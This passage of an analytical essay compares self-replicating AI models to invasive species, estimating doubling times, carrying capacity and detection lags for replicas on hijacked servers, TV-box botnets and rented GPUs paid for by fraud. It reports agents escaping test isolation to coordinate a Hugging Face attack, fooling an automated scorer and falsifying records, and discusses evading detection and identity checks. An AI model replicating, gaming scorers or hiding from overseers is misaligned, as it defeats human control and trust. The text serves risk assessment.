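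Boxes in twenty different homes can also work together over the internet, whereas groups of five deer released in twenty different valleys may never meet. These boxes would be slower than the ones in the experiment, which shared a local network and took about 2.6 seconds to generate each token. If data had to pass between boxes 15 times per token, a delay of 50 milliseconds each time would add 0.75 seconds. With 100 exchanges per token, the delays would add 5 seconds and cut the speed by two-thirds.

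A large group of boxes is also fragile. Suppose each box has a 1% chance per day of being unplugged or cleaned, and the instance fails if it loses any of its 15 boxes. Over a 71-hour set-up, 36% of instances would fail, and over 150 hours, 61% would. With a 61% failure rate, the population would shrink even if every surviving instance made a replica. But a single spare box would reduce the 71-hour failure rate from 36% to 8%. A replicator could avoid most of this problem by keeping spares or replacing lost boxes, but it would have to capture and coordinate more devices.

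Some designs don't need a minimum group. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* describes the Toronto worm, in which weak devices send their queries to an infected machine with a GPU. One such machine could do the work of many groups of TV boxes.

### A ceiling from the Kimwolf botnet

Kimwolf included more than two million cheap devices at its peak, which gives some idea of how many a replicator might reach. Zhou and Freeman calculate that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma, at 15 devices per instance.

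This rough estimate of carrying capacity assumes that every device has enough memory, stays switched on and can exchange data with its group. But Kimwolf exploited particular kinds of device, and an agent that can set itself up on unfamiliar hardware might reach others. Manufacturers can reduce the carrying capacity by selling devices with better default security. UK rules, for example, no longer allow default passwords on such devices.

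All 133,000 instances together would have about as much inference capacity as 40 H100s, so one H100 would match roughly 3,300 instances, or 50,000 TV boxes. The 13,000 replicas in Palisade's simulation would occupy 26,000 H100s. The boxes could therefore support ten times as many instances with less than a six-hundredth of the computing power, which makes the number of instances a poor guide to how much work the population could do.

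Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device. That is the total work, which a growing population would divide among more and more agents. Growing from one instance to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. At three to six days per doubling, that would take seven to fifteen weeks if every attempt succeeded, no instances were lost and devices stayed easy to find. None of those conditions is likely to hold, so the real time would be longer, but the agent-years alone do not show that it would take years.

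### Notes passed from one generation to the next

Exact copies of a weight file cannot evolve, as Hintze pointed out, but a parent can pass on more than its weights. Zhou and Freeman let instances of Qwen3.5-9B read earlier instances' notes on setting up inference. The success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports the 84% for the fifth generation.

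Digital Trends compares this to Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The model's weights stayed the same, but later instances started with more information about what had worked and what had failed. The notes are also a little like the enzymes that a dividing bacterium passes to its daughter cells.

The notes could speed up growth considerably. Suppose that each attempt takes the 28 to 51 hours estimated for Qwen3.5-9B and that only the set-up can fail. The population would double every 2.2 to 4.0 days with a success rate of 45%, and every 1.3 to 2.4 days with a rate of 84%. The notes would also let the population survive heavier losses. If owners removed 40% of the instances during each attempt, it would shrink by 13% per attempt at the lower success rate and grow by 10% at the higher one.

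Such a population could go through a prolonged lag, stagnating or declining while its instances accumulated useful notes, then begin to grow even though neither the weights nor the supply of hosts had changed. Five generations of 28 to 51 hours take 6 to 11 days, so the lag might be short by biological standards. But a small, shrinking population could die out before its notes improved enough for it to grow.

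These calculations extrapolate far beyond the result. The test covered only the set-up, and notes that help with one type of device may be useless or misleading on another. An instance can pass on a mistaken conclusion as easily as a correct one. Still, the experiment shows one way copies of the same model could become better at reproducing without anyone releasing a new model.

### Removal and detection

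Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. That makes it harder to eliminate completely, but to stop it from growing, owners and internet providers only have to remove instances faster than new ones appear.

The botnet Mirai, which spread over household devices in 2016, suggests how fast infections can be removed. According to the figures NDTV takes from the study, 92% of infections were gone in 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected homes, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a constant rate, those percentages correspond to half-lives of 3.8 and 7.2 days. Gemma's doubling time would be three to six days at best, so quarantine might stop or nearly stop a population of Gemma instances from growing. The slower removal rate would probably not be enough.

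Removal is even more effective because an instance needs 15 boxes. If each box has a half-life of 3.8 days, a group of 15 has an even chance of losing at least one within about six hours. An instance would have to keep replacing boxes to complete a set-up that takes three days or more. At these rates, slowness would help defenders a great deal as long as they knew which homes were infected, although Centrum.cz suggests that it might not.

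Finding those homes could take a while. Security journalist Brian Krebs has described how millions of similar boxes relayed other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. A replicator would be more conspicuous, because it would have to move files of several gigabytes and keep its boxes constantly communicating with each other. Few households monitor their traffic closely enough to notice, so any lag in detection would depend mainly on internet providers.

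The inherent lag would be much longer than on GPU servers. Growing from one instance to 1,000 takes ten doublings, or about one to two months at Gemma's best rates, compared with about nine hours in Palisade's simulation. Those 1,000 instances would occupy only 15,000 boxes, less than 1% of Kimwolf's peak.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

No current model both fits on cheap devices and completes the sequence reliably. To estimate when one might, Zhou and Freeman used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with about 30 billion parameters will reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. They write that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times reports a slightly stronger claim, that small models would be able to replicate autonomously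 by the end of the year.

The forecast assumes that a general capability score predicts success at replication. Palisade's results cast some doubt on this, because the smaller of its two Qwen models succeeded more often. They also make the forecast look less ambitious, since that model has only 27 billion parameters. But its success on GPU servers does not show that a model of that size could replicate on TV boxes. A better model would also not finish the job faster on those boxes unless it needed fewer tokens.

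Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, presents the threat as less novel than it seems. When his article appeared on 31 October, it was too early to judge the forecast, which still had two months to run. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged in their study that no full rogue replicator existed yet. Repeating the eight-device experiment with a model of about 30 billion parameters and no help from GLM-5.2 would be the most direct test. The forecast concerns what small models can do, so the absence of an outbreak by the end of the year would not refute it. A model might have the ability without anyone releasing it as a worm.

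## AI agents that must pay for their compute

A replica on a hijacked server or TV box pays nothing for its hardware, but it loses that hardware when the owner notices. An agent with money could rent a host instead, and the owner would have little reason to remove it as long as it paid its bills. But every instance would then have to earn enough to pay for each hour it runs.

### METR's threat model

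METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, examined how agents might come to pay for their own compute in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). The sequence begins when the weights of a capable model leave its developer's control, because the developer releases them, a thief takes them or the model copies itself out. Some instances then run without human control, perhaps because someone deliberately allows it. They earn money, legally or otherwise, and spend it on compute to run more instances, which earn more money. They also hide well enough that the authorities cannot shut most of them down. Only after these steps would the population be large and durable enough to do serious damage.

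METR found no decisive barrier to this sequence. As a possible source of income, it considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Cloud providers might refuse customers who cannot prove their identity, but METR thought agents could use shell companies to pass basic checks. Agents could also buy gaming graphics cards from shops, and METR estimated that such cards make up about 10% of the computing power available for inference. Experts METR consulted thought agents could hide most of their machines by using known anonymity techniques competently.

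The income figure measures how much money the fraud brings in, not how much agents could take. Human criminals already compete for that money, and banks would probably tighten their checks if losses rose. Spending the money may be harder than stealing it, since companies that rent out GPUs keep records and governments can regulate them. But many graphics cards are untracked, some countries will have laxer rules than others, and some people will buy hardware for a stranger for a good fee. These loopholes could probably keep some agents running, but they would help much less with acquiring a large share of the world's GPUs.

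METR nonetheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. Several uncertain steps would all have to happen, and even then it is unclear whether rogue agents would do much more harm than people could with the same models. Neither reason depends on how fast the agents could multiply, but a simple budget gives a rough estimate of that speed.

### Growth paid for from surplus

Suppose that an instance earns w dollars an hour and pays c dollars an hour for its host. If starting a replica costs K dollars, and the population spends its whole surplus on replicas, N instances can pay for N(w − c)/K new ones each hour. The growth rate is therefore

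r = (w − c)/K

An agent that earns $3 an hour and pays $1.50 an hour for compute has $1.50 an hour left to spend on making copies. If each new copy costs $15 to start and every agent spends its whole surplus on copying, the population grows at a rate of 0.1 per hour and doubles in about seven hours. A herd likewise can grow only on the food left over after its animals have kept themselves alive.

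This assumes that the instances pool their money. If each instance saved separately, it would need ten hours to collect $15, so the population would double only every ten hours. Pooling speeds up growth, but investigators can use the payments to trace one instance from another. Whoever deployed the agents may want a share of the money. If the deployer takes half of the surplus, the pooled population doubles every 14 hours.

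A larger surplus speeds up growth only until set-up time becomes the limit. If each instance sets up one replica at a time and each set-up takes 45 minutes, the population cannot double in less than 45 minutes, however much the instances earn. With K at $15, an instance would need a surplus of about $14 an hour to reach that limit. At a surplus of $1.50 an hour, the 45-minute set-up adds only half an hour to the doubling time, so faster copying would make little difference.

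If an instance's hourly earnings, w, are below its hourly compute cost, c, the population eventually shrinks no matter how fast it copies. Suppose an instance earns $1 an hour, pays $1.50 an hour for compute and has $50 in savings. Alone, it can run for 100 hours. If it immediately spends $15 on a replica that earns and pays the same amounts, the two lose $1 an hour between them, and the remaining $35 lasts only 35 hours.

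Outside funding can hide such losses for a while. A backer with $100,000 could keep 100 of these instances running for about 12 weeks, and an observer might mistake them for an established population. New arrivals similarly maintained the numbers of the Adriatic clam.

Income is the least certain number in this budget. People have let agents try to support themselves through prediction markets, freelance work and crypto token sales. Some report success, but many of those reports come from people selling advice on how to do it. An instance could also earn more than a single worker doing the same task, because inference software can handle many requests at once on one host.

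### A ceiling set by total income

Agents that all earn their money from the same fraud or the same kind of freelance work will eventually exhaust it. If their total income cannot exceed M dollars an hour and each instance costs c dollars an hour to run, the population cannot exceed M/c for long. METR's estimated range for email fraud includes an income of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which would support about 28,000 instances at $1.50 an hour each.

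In the example, each instance earns $3 an hour until there are about 14,000 of them, which together earn the whole million. A population starting from one instance would reach that size in four days. After that, additional instances share the same income, so growth slows, and the distance to the ceiling halves about every seven hours.

Faster copying would bring the population to this ceiling sooner but would not raise it. Lower rent would raise the ceiling in proportion, and so would a model that does equally profitable work on cheaper hardware. The running cost therefore matters more than the copying cost in the long run, and it is also much larger.

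### What copying and running cost

Moving the weights is cheap at most providers. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists $0.12 per gibibyte (1.07 gigabytes) for data sent to North America or Europe, so transferring Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (119 gigabytes) costs about $13. The first 200 gibibytes a month are free on Google's slower Standard Tier. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists 100 free gigabytes a month. Akamai's *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU* lists half a cent per gigabyte, or 60 cents for the whole file, and the GPU cloud company Lambda advertises clusters with no transfer fees. Google does not charge for incoming data, so a replica there could download its weights from a public website for free.

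The model needs two H100s. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed rentals at $2.74 per GPU-hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those rates, two H100s cost about $5.50 to $7 an hour. Google's $13 transfer costs about as much as two hours of running the model, and a month of running it costs 300 to 400 times as much as the transfer.

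The table shows how the choice of hardware changes the monthly bill and the number of instances that $1 million a day could support.

| Host | Model it could run | Cost per hour | Cost per month | Instances supported by $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One older RTX 6000 (Akamai) | A small compressed model, such as Gemma4-26B-A4B | $1.50 | $1,100 | 27,800 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 (Akamai) | Qwen3.6-27B | $3.00 | $2,200 | 13,900 |
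| Two H100s, completed rentals | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $5.48 | $4,000 | 7,600 |
| Two H100s, advertised price | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $7.06 | $5,200 | 5,900 |

The example's $1.50 an hour pays for a small model on an old card. A more capable model would presumably earn more, but on two H100s it would have to earn nearly four times as much to break even. GLM-5.2, which is over a terabyte, would need at least 13 H100s, which cost more than $35 an hour.

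The start-up cost of $15 is realistic for hosts rented by the hour. Renting two H100s for 45 minutes costs $4 or $5, and the transfer adds up to $13. If only one attempt in three succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's experiments, the cost of each working replica and the doubling time would both triple. Copying to a rented host should be easier, though, because the agent has full access and can choose a machine that suits its software.

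### Rental prices and availability

Rents can change enough within a month to turn a growing population into a shrinking one. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn put H100 rent at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. An instance that needs two H100s and earns $6 an hour would have gone from a surplus of 62 cents an hour to a loss of 56 cents, with no change in the agent or its skill at copying.

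The price varies by index. The index that EconoTimes cites stood at about $2.62 in mid-September, well below Ornn's figure from the week before. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a third measure, which combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces and stands at $2.82. The SemiAnalysis index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025. At a fixed total income, that fall would have more than doubled the number of instances a population could support.

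In 2026 the trend has mostly reversed. Rents had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These increases reflect demand from ordinary AI companies, which a rogue population would have to outbid. If that population became large, its own demand would raise its costs further.

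An agent that can pay may still find no machine to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early spring, on-demand capacity was sold out across all GPU types, and customers would not give up their machines even at higher prices. Finding 64 H100s or H200s was difficult, half of the providers asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some large providers no longer rented out single servers. In such a market, the supply of machines would limit the agent population long before its income did. The October listings suggest that some on-demand machines are on offer again, although an advertised price does not guarantee that one is free.

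Most of the market by value consists of contracts for several months or years. These usually require a prepayment, which raises the start-up cost. In March, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour. Two GPUs for a year cost about $41,000, and a typical prepayment of 25% is about $10,300. If an instance again earns twice its rent, or $9.40 an hour, it has a surplus of $5.87 an hour because a quarter of the rent is already paid. The population then doubles about every seven weeks instead of every seven hours.

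At that pace, providers would only have to close half of the accounts every seven weeks to stop the growth, and each closure might also cost the agents whatever remained of a prepayment. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers sublet their clusters. The agents could avoid the contracts by renting from these customers, but they would probably pay more.

### Lags in a population that pays its way

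With the example's figures, growth from one instance to a thousand takes about three days on hourly rentals and would take about 17 months on one-year contracts. Providers' rental terms can thus make the difference between an inherent lag of days and one comparable to those of fast-spreading animals.

A prolonged lag could occur while income barely covers costs. If each instance earns $3 an hour, pays $2.90 an hour to rent compute, and costs $15 to start, the population doubles only about every four days. If the rent then falls to $1.50, it doubles about every seven hours. A better open-weight model could also end the lag by raising the agents' income. The agents' accounts would show whether lower rent or higher income was responsible.

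The detection lag may be longer on rented machines than on stolen ones. A hijacked GPU server runs slowly for its owner or adds an unexplained amount to the electricity bill, whereas a rented one looks normal to the provider because customers run AI models on such machines all day. Providers may find other signs, such as many linked new accounts or customers who can't be reached by phone, but they would lose revenue by acting on a suspicion about a paying customer.

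### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent can also buy inference from a company that runs the model on its own servers. The agent sends requests through an API, an interface for other programs, and pays for the tokens it uses. A small set of text files distinguishes one such agent from another. These files contain its instructions, its memories and a description of its character. For an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, they take up about 50 kilobytes. Some writers on AI safety use the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that spread by copying these files. *RepliBench* considered this "API only" route in 2025.

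The files are more than two million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and take a fraction of a second to send. The new copy can download the harness from a public website. It also needs an ordinary server, and several hosting companies offer free plans that would be enough. The harder parts are likely to be opening accounts on websites designed to keep bots out and finding a way to pay for the model.

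Paying a provider per token costs about as much as renting GPUs if the agent works constantly. SemiAnalysis reported paying around $5 per million tokens on average for its own use of AI tools. At that price, an agent that used a million tokens an hour would spend $5 an hour, slightly less than the rent for two H100s. A less busy agent would pay much less than the rent, because it shares the provider's machines with other customers. At 50,000 tokens an hour, it would pay 25 cents an hour.

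The start-up cost K could be close to zero for these agents. Their growth would then depend on how quickly they can open accounts, and the population could very soon reach the largest size its income can support. After that, the ability to copy in a fraction of a second would do almost nothing to help the population grow.

Paying per token also makes it easier for an agent to survive a period without income. An instance on rented GPUs pays for every hour, including those in which it earns nothing, and loses its host when the money runs out. An agent that uses an API can stop making requests and leave its files on a free server until a person or a scheduled program starts it again. Such files are not instances, but they could restart a population after every instance had stopped, much as buried seeds can restore a plant population. This is an inference from how the systems work, as nobody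 has documented a case.

These agents are highly vulnerable because they depend on the provider, which can stop them by closing their accounts. If they all use the same company's model, that company could shut down the whole population with one decision. However, the provider must first find their requests among trillions of tokens a day from legitimate customers, many of whom also run agents that work unsupervised for long periods. An agent might also switch to another company or to an open-weight model on a rented host. Using open weights would remove the provider's control, but the agent would have to pay for GPUs and, at present, would usually have a less capable model.

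Unlike exact copies of weights, these agents can also change, because an agent can edit its own instructions before copying them. Versions that earn more or avoid detection longer will leave more copies. Intelligent editing could find improvements faster than random mutation does, but it could also pass on mistakes, as happened with the notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. It is unknown whether such a population would adapt, or how quickly.

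### The forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes what a large population of self-supporting agents might look like. It branches off from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read story about rapid AI progress. In this scenario, a model capable of replicating without human control appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue agents follows about six months later, after a developer releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running.

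About 70% of the agents exist to earn money. Ånestrand says this share is large because people give these agents starting funds and because agents that focus on income can pay for more copies. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare with government money, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are destructive. The total number of agents rises to about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

This growth is slower than the budget model's, which has a doubling time of seven hours. If the wave had begun with a single instance in July, it would have needed about 17 doublings by November, or about one a week. The tenfold increase in early 2027 takes a little over three doublings, at roughly six weeks each. Ånestrand expects bottlenecks to slow growth as the population approaches saturation. In the scenario, governments and AI companies shut down the most harmful agents first.

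The scenario was fairly accurate about the ability to replicate. Palisade's agents showed this ability by May 2026, although they did so on prepared machines and did not have to earn any money. There is no sign of the population that Ånestrand described. As of mid-October, Zhou and Freeman knew of no full rogue replicator, and growth from zero to 100,000 in the next few weeks would have been extremely fast by the scenario's standards.

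A few hundred agents that pay for their own compute might escape notice, so the record cannot rule out a small population. A population of 100,000 would be very hard to overlook. If each agent used two H100s at October's price, they would spend $4.8 billion a year, many times what METR thought agents could earn from 5% of the email fraud market. Even if each agent spent only $1.50 an hour, they would need $1.3 billion a year, although state funding would cover part of that in the scenario.

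They would also need 200,000 H100s, in a year when ordinary customers had trouble finding 64. Ånestrand's agents could have used gaming cards or older hardware instead, and agents that buy tokens need no GPUs of their own. But the shortage suggests that agents renting data-centre GPUs could not have multiplied as the scenario describes, even if they could copy themselves and earn money. In the scenario, governments try to restrict the supply in early 2027 by requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities thoroughly. Many agents get around the checks through hacking, fake identities and human helpers.

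Ånestrand also describes how a provider might respond if it discovered such customers. In this fictional scenario, a provider notices in early 2027 that several accounts are buying large amounts of compute with cryptocurrency and running extremely demanding workloads, and it realizes that the customer is probably a highly capable AI. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider or one of its employees copies the model's weights and sells access to them on the dark web. The incentive is plausible, since a provider that would lose money by reporting a rogue customer has a reason to stay quiet. Its silence would lengthen the detection lag even after somebody had found the agents.

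## Which invasion dynamics carry over to copied models

A population of deer or copied models takes 13.3 doublings to grow from one individual to 10,000, so the inherent lag is 13.3 times the doubling time. The table gives this lag for all six cases. The ungulate row uses the fastest growth expected of a species with a four-year generation time. The row for GPU servers uses Palisade's simulator, and the last two rows use calculations that leave out failed attempts and lost instances.

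| Case | Doubling time | What sets the pace | Ceiling | From 1 to 10,000 | Kind of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced ungulates | 2.8 years | Growing up and breeding | Food | 37 years | Inherent; perhaps prolonged in 17 of 36 herds |
| Introduced plants and birds | 3.7 years for the range of Sahara mustard; few other estimates | Maturity, pollinators, suitable sites | Suitable habitat | 49 years at the mustard's rate | Inherent; often prolonged; late detection distorts many records |
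| Slammer | 6 to 10 seconds | Search for vulnerable machines | Unpatched machines | About 2 minutes | Inherent, with a short detection lag |
| Models on GPU servers | 53 minutes | Break-in and set-up; on the open internet, probably the search | Reachable machines with enough free GPU memory | 12 hours | Inherent; no test of other kinds |
| Small model on TV boxes | 3 to 6 days | Inference speed | About 133,000 instances | 40 to 80 days | Inherent; detection probably slow |
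| Agents that pay for compute | 7 hours to 7 weeks | Surplus income and rental terms | Total income, or machines for rent | 4 days to 1.8 years | Inherent; prolonged if income barely covers costs |

The ungulates' lag is about ten million times as long as Slammer's. Noticing a population at 1,000 instead of 10,000 shortens its apparent lag by 3.3 doublings, which is nine years for the ungulates and three hours for the simulated replicas.

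Some populations might reach their ceiling first, since 10,000 replicas of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would need 20,000 H100s.

In most of the AI cases, the inherent lag is too short to explain a long period of rarity. A population that took a year to grow from one instance to 10,000 would double every 27 days on average, and in the table only agents on long rental contracts double that slowly. In the other cases, a year of rarity would suggest a prolonged lag, or an estimate that omits a major factor, such as the search for hosts.

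### Small numbers

An introduced deer needs a mate to reproduce, and many plants need pollen from a neighbour. These causes of an Allee effect don't apply to AI instances, because an instance can make a replica alone. The 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment together ran a single instance, so they are not an exception.

Agents that pay their way could face a true Allee effect if some of their costs do not depend on their number. A shell company, for example, may cost about the same whether it serves one instance or a hundred. If such fixed costs come to F dollars an hour for the whole population, the growth rate becomes

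r = (w − c − F/N)/K

A population of N AI instances grows only if N is larger than F/(w − c), where F is the population's fixed costs per hour, w is what each instance earns per hour, and c is what each pays for compute per hour. If each instance earns $3 and pays $1.50 for compute, and fixed costs are $15 an hour, the threshold is ten instances. Below it, the agents use up their savings. If K, the cost of starting a replica, is $15, twenty instances grow at 0.05 per hour and a hundred grow at 0.09. Nobody has measured F, and a backer who paid the fixed costs would remove the threshold.

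Large numbers also have a disadvantage for copied models, because each additional instance gives defenders another chance to find one, study it and learn to recognize the rest. If defenders have a 1% chance of finding any given instance in a week, their chance of finding at least one is about 10% with ten instances and nearly 100% with 1,000. In that respect a small population is safer, which is the opposite of an Allee effect.

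### The Hugging Face incident and propagule pressure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents for a hacking test on 8 July and intended to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were exchanging them, and by 13 July about 1,200 had done so. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

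The number of participating agents rose from 50 to 1,200 in about five days because agents that were already running discovered the messages, and because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The investigators did not describe agents setting up other agents. The growth amounts to 4.6 doublings, or roughly one a day, and would look like an invasion on a graph, but the number of participants reflected how much compute OpenAI had allocated to the test.

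The launches have a counterpart in propagule pressure. Batch size corresponds to the number of individuals released, and the number of batches to the number of separate introductions. An operator can raise both far higher than is possible with deer. If 700 agents had been able to replicate and had started at the same time, they would have needed 3.8 doublings to reach 10,000. That would take about three and a half hours at 53 minutes per doubling, or 11 to 12 days at three days per doubling.

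The incident also suggests one way larger groups might do better per individual. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. Ecologists would look for an Allee effect in such a group, as they do in animals that hunt together. However, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, so the evidence does not show that cooperation would help them replicate.

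Much of the activity ended as abruptly as it had begun, with many runs stopping early on 12 July. These included a large share of two batches that had started at different times. METR did not know why they all stopped then. Agents on one company's machines can easily stop within the same hour, whereas individuals of different ages in a wild population rarely die that close together.

### Arrival without establishment

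Agents may be able to start running without permission long before they can keep doing so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. These are groups of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

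Keeping a deployment going would have been much harder than starting one. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by secureainow, reports that METR thought the agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to make a deployment withstand a serious investigation. In invasion biology, this corresponds to a species that could plausibly arrive but not plausibly establish itself.

A rogue deployment would be expected to fail for a different reason than a small animal population usually does. Five deer in an empty valley can die out through bad luck, even if nobody is looking for them. A rogue deployment might run without trouble until somebody investigated and then lose every instance at once, so its survival would depend on the length of the detection lag.

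METR's assessment is limited evidence about populations. The agents were already running on company machines, so they did not need to copy their weights to a new host to start a rogue deployment. The assessment also ended almost four months before the Hugging Face attack, and METR warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months. In July, hundreds of agents did act together outside their assigned task for several days, but they depended on OpenAI's compute throughout, so the incident does not show that they could have survived without it.

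### Adaptation with identical weights

Exact copies of a weight file cannot evolve, but instances can differ in their instructions and in the notes they inherit. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can change the weights. An instance can also add an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that alters a model's behaviour without changing the original file. If replicas receive these changes, the population has heritable variation.

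A long lag can precede noticeable growth even if a favourable change happens early. Suppose 1,000 instances only replace their losses, and one acquires a change that lets its descendants double every day. After five days, the total has risen by about 3%. After ten days, the improved line has about 1,000 members and the population has doubled. An observer would see more than a week of stagnation followed by rapid growth. In a herd that doubles every three years, ten doublings would take 30 years.

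Copied models could skip this wait by sharing the change directly with existing instances. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent that joined about ten hours after the messages began received a dossier of research from the first participant, which had the same task but was neither its parent nor its offspring. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports a comparison between such borrowing in software and the exchange of genes between bacteria, which can pass antibiotic resistance from one lineage to another.

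Variation also affects how well a population survives countermeasures. Suppose a security tool removes every instance it recognizes. If 1,000 instances are identical, it removes all of them or none. If ten differ from the rest and the tool misses only those, they need 6.6 doublings to restore the population to 1,000. That takes under six hours if each doubling takes 53 minutes, and 20 days if each takes three days. The tool would not recognize any of the new instances. Bacteria recover from an antibiotic in the same way when a few cells are resistant.

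### Changes in the environment

A stalled population can start growing when its surroundings change, as the water fleas in Lake Mendota did after a cool summer. For copied models, cheaper compute or a better open-weight model could have this effect. A newly discovered vulnerability in widely used software could too, because it would shorten the search for hosts.

Suppose that finding a suitable machine takes 24 hours and setting up a replica takes 45 minutes. If a new vulnerability makes suitable machines ten times as common, the search shrinks to 2.4 hours and the whole attempt from 24.75 hours to 3.15. The population then grows almost eight times as fast. If suitable machines become a hundred times as common, the population grows 25 times as fast as it did originally. At that point set-up takes most of the time, so speeding up the search further would have less effect.

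Such a release might not last. A restored forest can support more birds for decades, but owners begin to patch a vulnerability soon after they learn of it, so any burst of growth would be short. Better AI would also help both attackers and defenders. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade expects AI agents to dominate both sides of cybersecurity eventually, without predicting which side will gain more.

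If a new model and a new vulnerability appeared in the same week, logs could help separate their effects by showing whether agents were finding more hosts or succeeding on a larger share of them.

### Stored weights and seed banks

Many plants leave seeds in the soil that stay alive for years after the last adult has died. Because of this seed bank, a gardener who removes every visible weed may have to repeat the work for many seasons. Stored weights can have a similar effect, because removing all running instances does not remove the files, and the files of a popular open-weight model are on many disks.

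Seeds lose viability over time. If half the seeds in a seed bank die each year, about one in a thousand is left after ten years. A weight file on a working disk stays the same, and people can replace a damaged copy of a public model at any time. Waiting for the files to disappear would therefore not eradicate the model.

Unlike a seed, which carries a supply of energy and can germinate in response to warmth or light, a weight file cannot start by itself. It also lacks the harness, the instructions and any notes unless someone stored them with it.

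Dormancy could create a long gap in a population's history. If every instance stopped in March and a scheduled program started one again in September, observers would see six months of absence and then growth. No instances would exist during those months, so the delay would not be an inherent lag or a result of slow reproduction. The wait could help or harm the revived instance. It would have the same abilities as before, but compute might have become cheaper, and owners might have patched the weaknesses it used to exploit.

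Millions of people could download a model without any of them running an agent that replicates, so it would be misleading to count stored files as a dormant population. A seed bank is a useful comparison for how a population might return from those files, but the number of files can't be used to predict whether it will.

### Slow growth, concealment and discovery

Slow growth makes a population harder to notice in the short term, but it does not let the population become large before someone finds it. Suppose that each instance has a chance h of discovery per day, and that growth from one instance is exponential at rate r. The expected number of discoveries reaches one when the population is

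N = 1 + r/h

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, which corresponds to a chance of about 7% a day. If each instance faced that chance, a population that doubled every 53 minutes would have about 270 instances by the time its discovery became likely, after seven hours. A population that doubled every three days would stay hidden for longer, about six days, but would have only about four instances by then.

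Concealment has a stronger effect. If the daily chance of discovery falls to a tenth, the fast population reaches about 2,700 instances and the slow one about 34. The chance might be lower still on household devices that nobody monitors. A population could then remain hidden for weeks while growing at its normal rate, which would be a detection lag rather than a prolonged lag.

The formula assumes that investigators recognize what they have found. A company might remove a stolen program from one server without realizing that copies exist elsewhere. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated after the Hugging Face attack, agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale. Agents could therefore corrupt the records that investigators use to trace an AI population, a problem botanists do not have with herbarium specimens.

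### The argument that copied models could evolve

The comparison with invasive species predates the experiments on replication. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AIs "could become like an invasive species" and out-compete humans. It based this warning on how capable AI might become and how well many AIs could cooperate, and did not estimate growth rates or lags.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in PNAS in April 2026, made a more detailed biological case. The team consists of two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems that spread or persist better leave more copies whether or not anyone wants them to. Darwinian evolution needs replication, inheritance, variation and selection. The team argues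 that AI systems may soon have all four outside human control. (A TechRadar headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison with invaders in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the article below it.)

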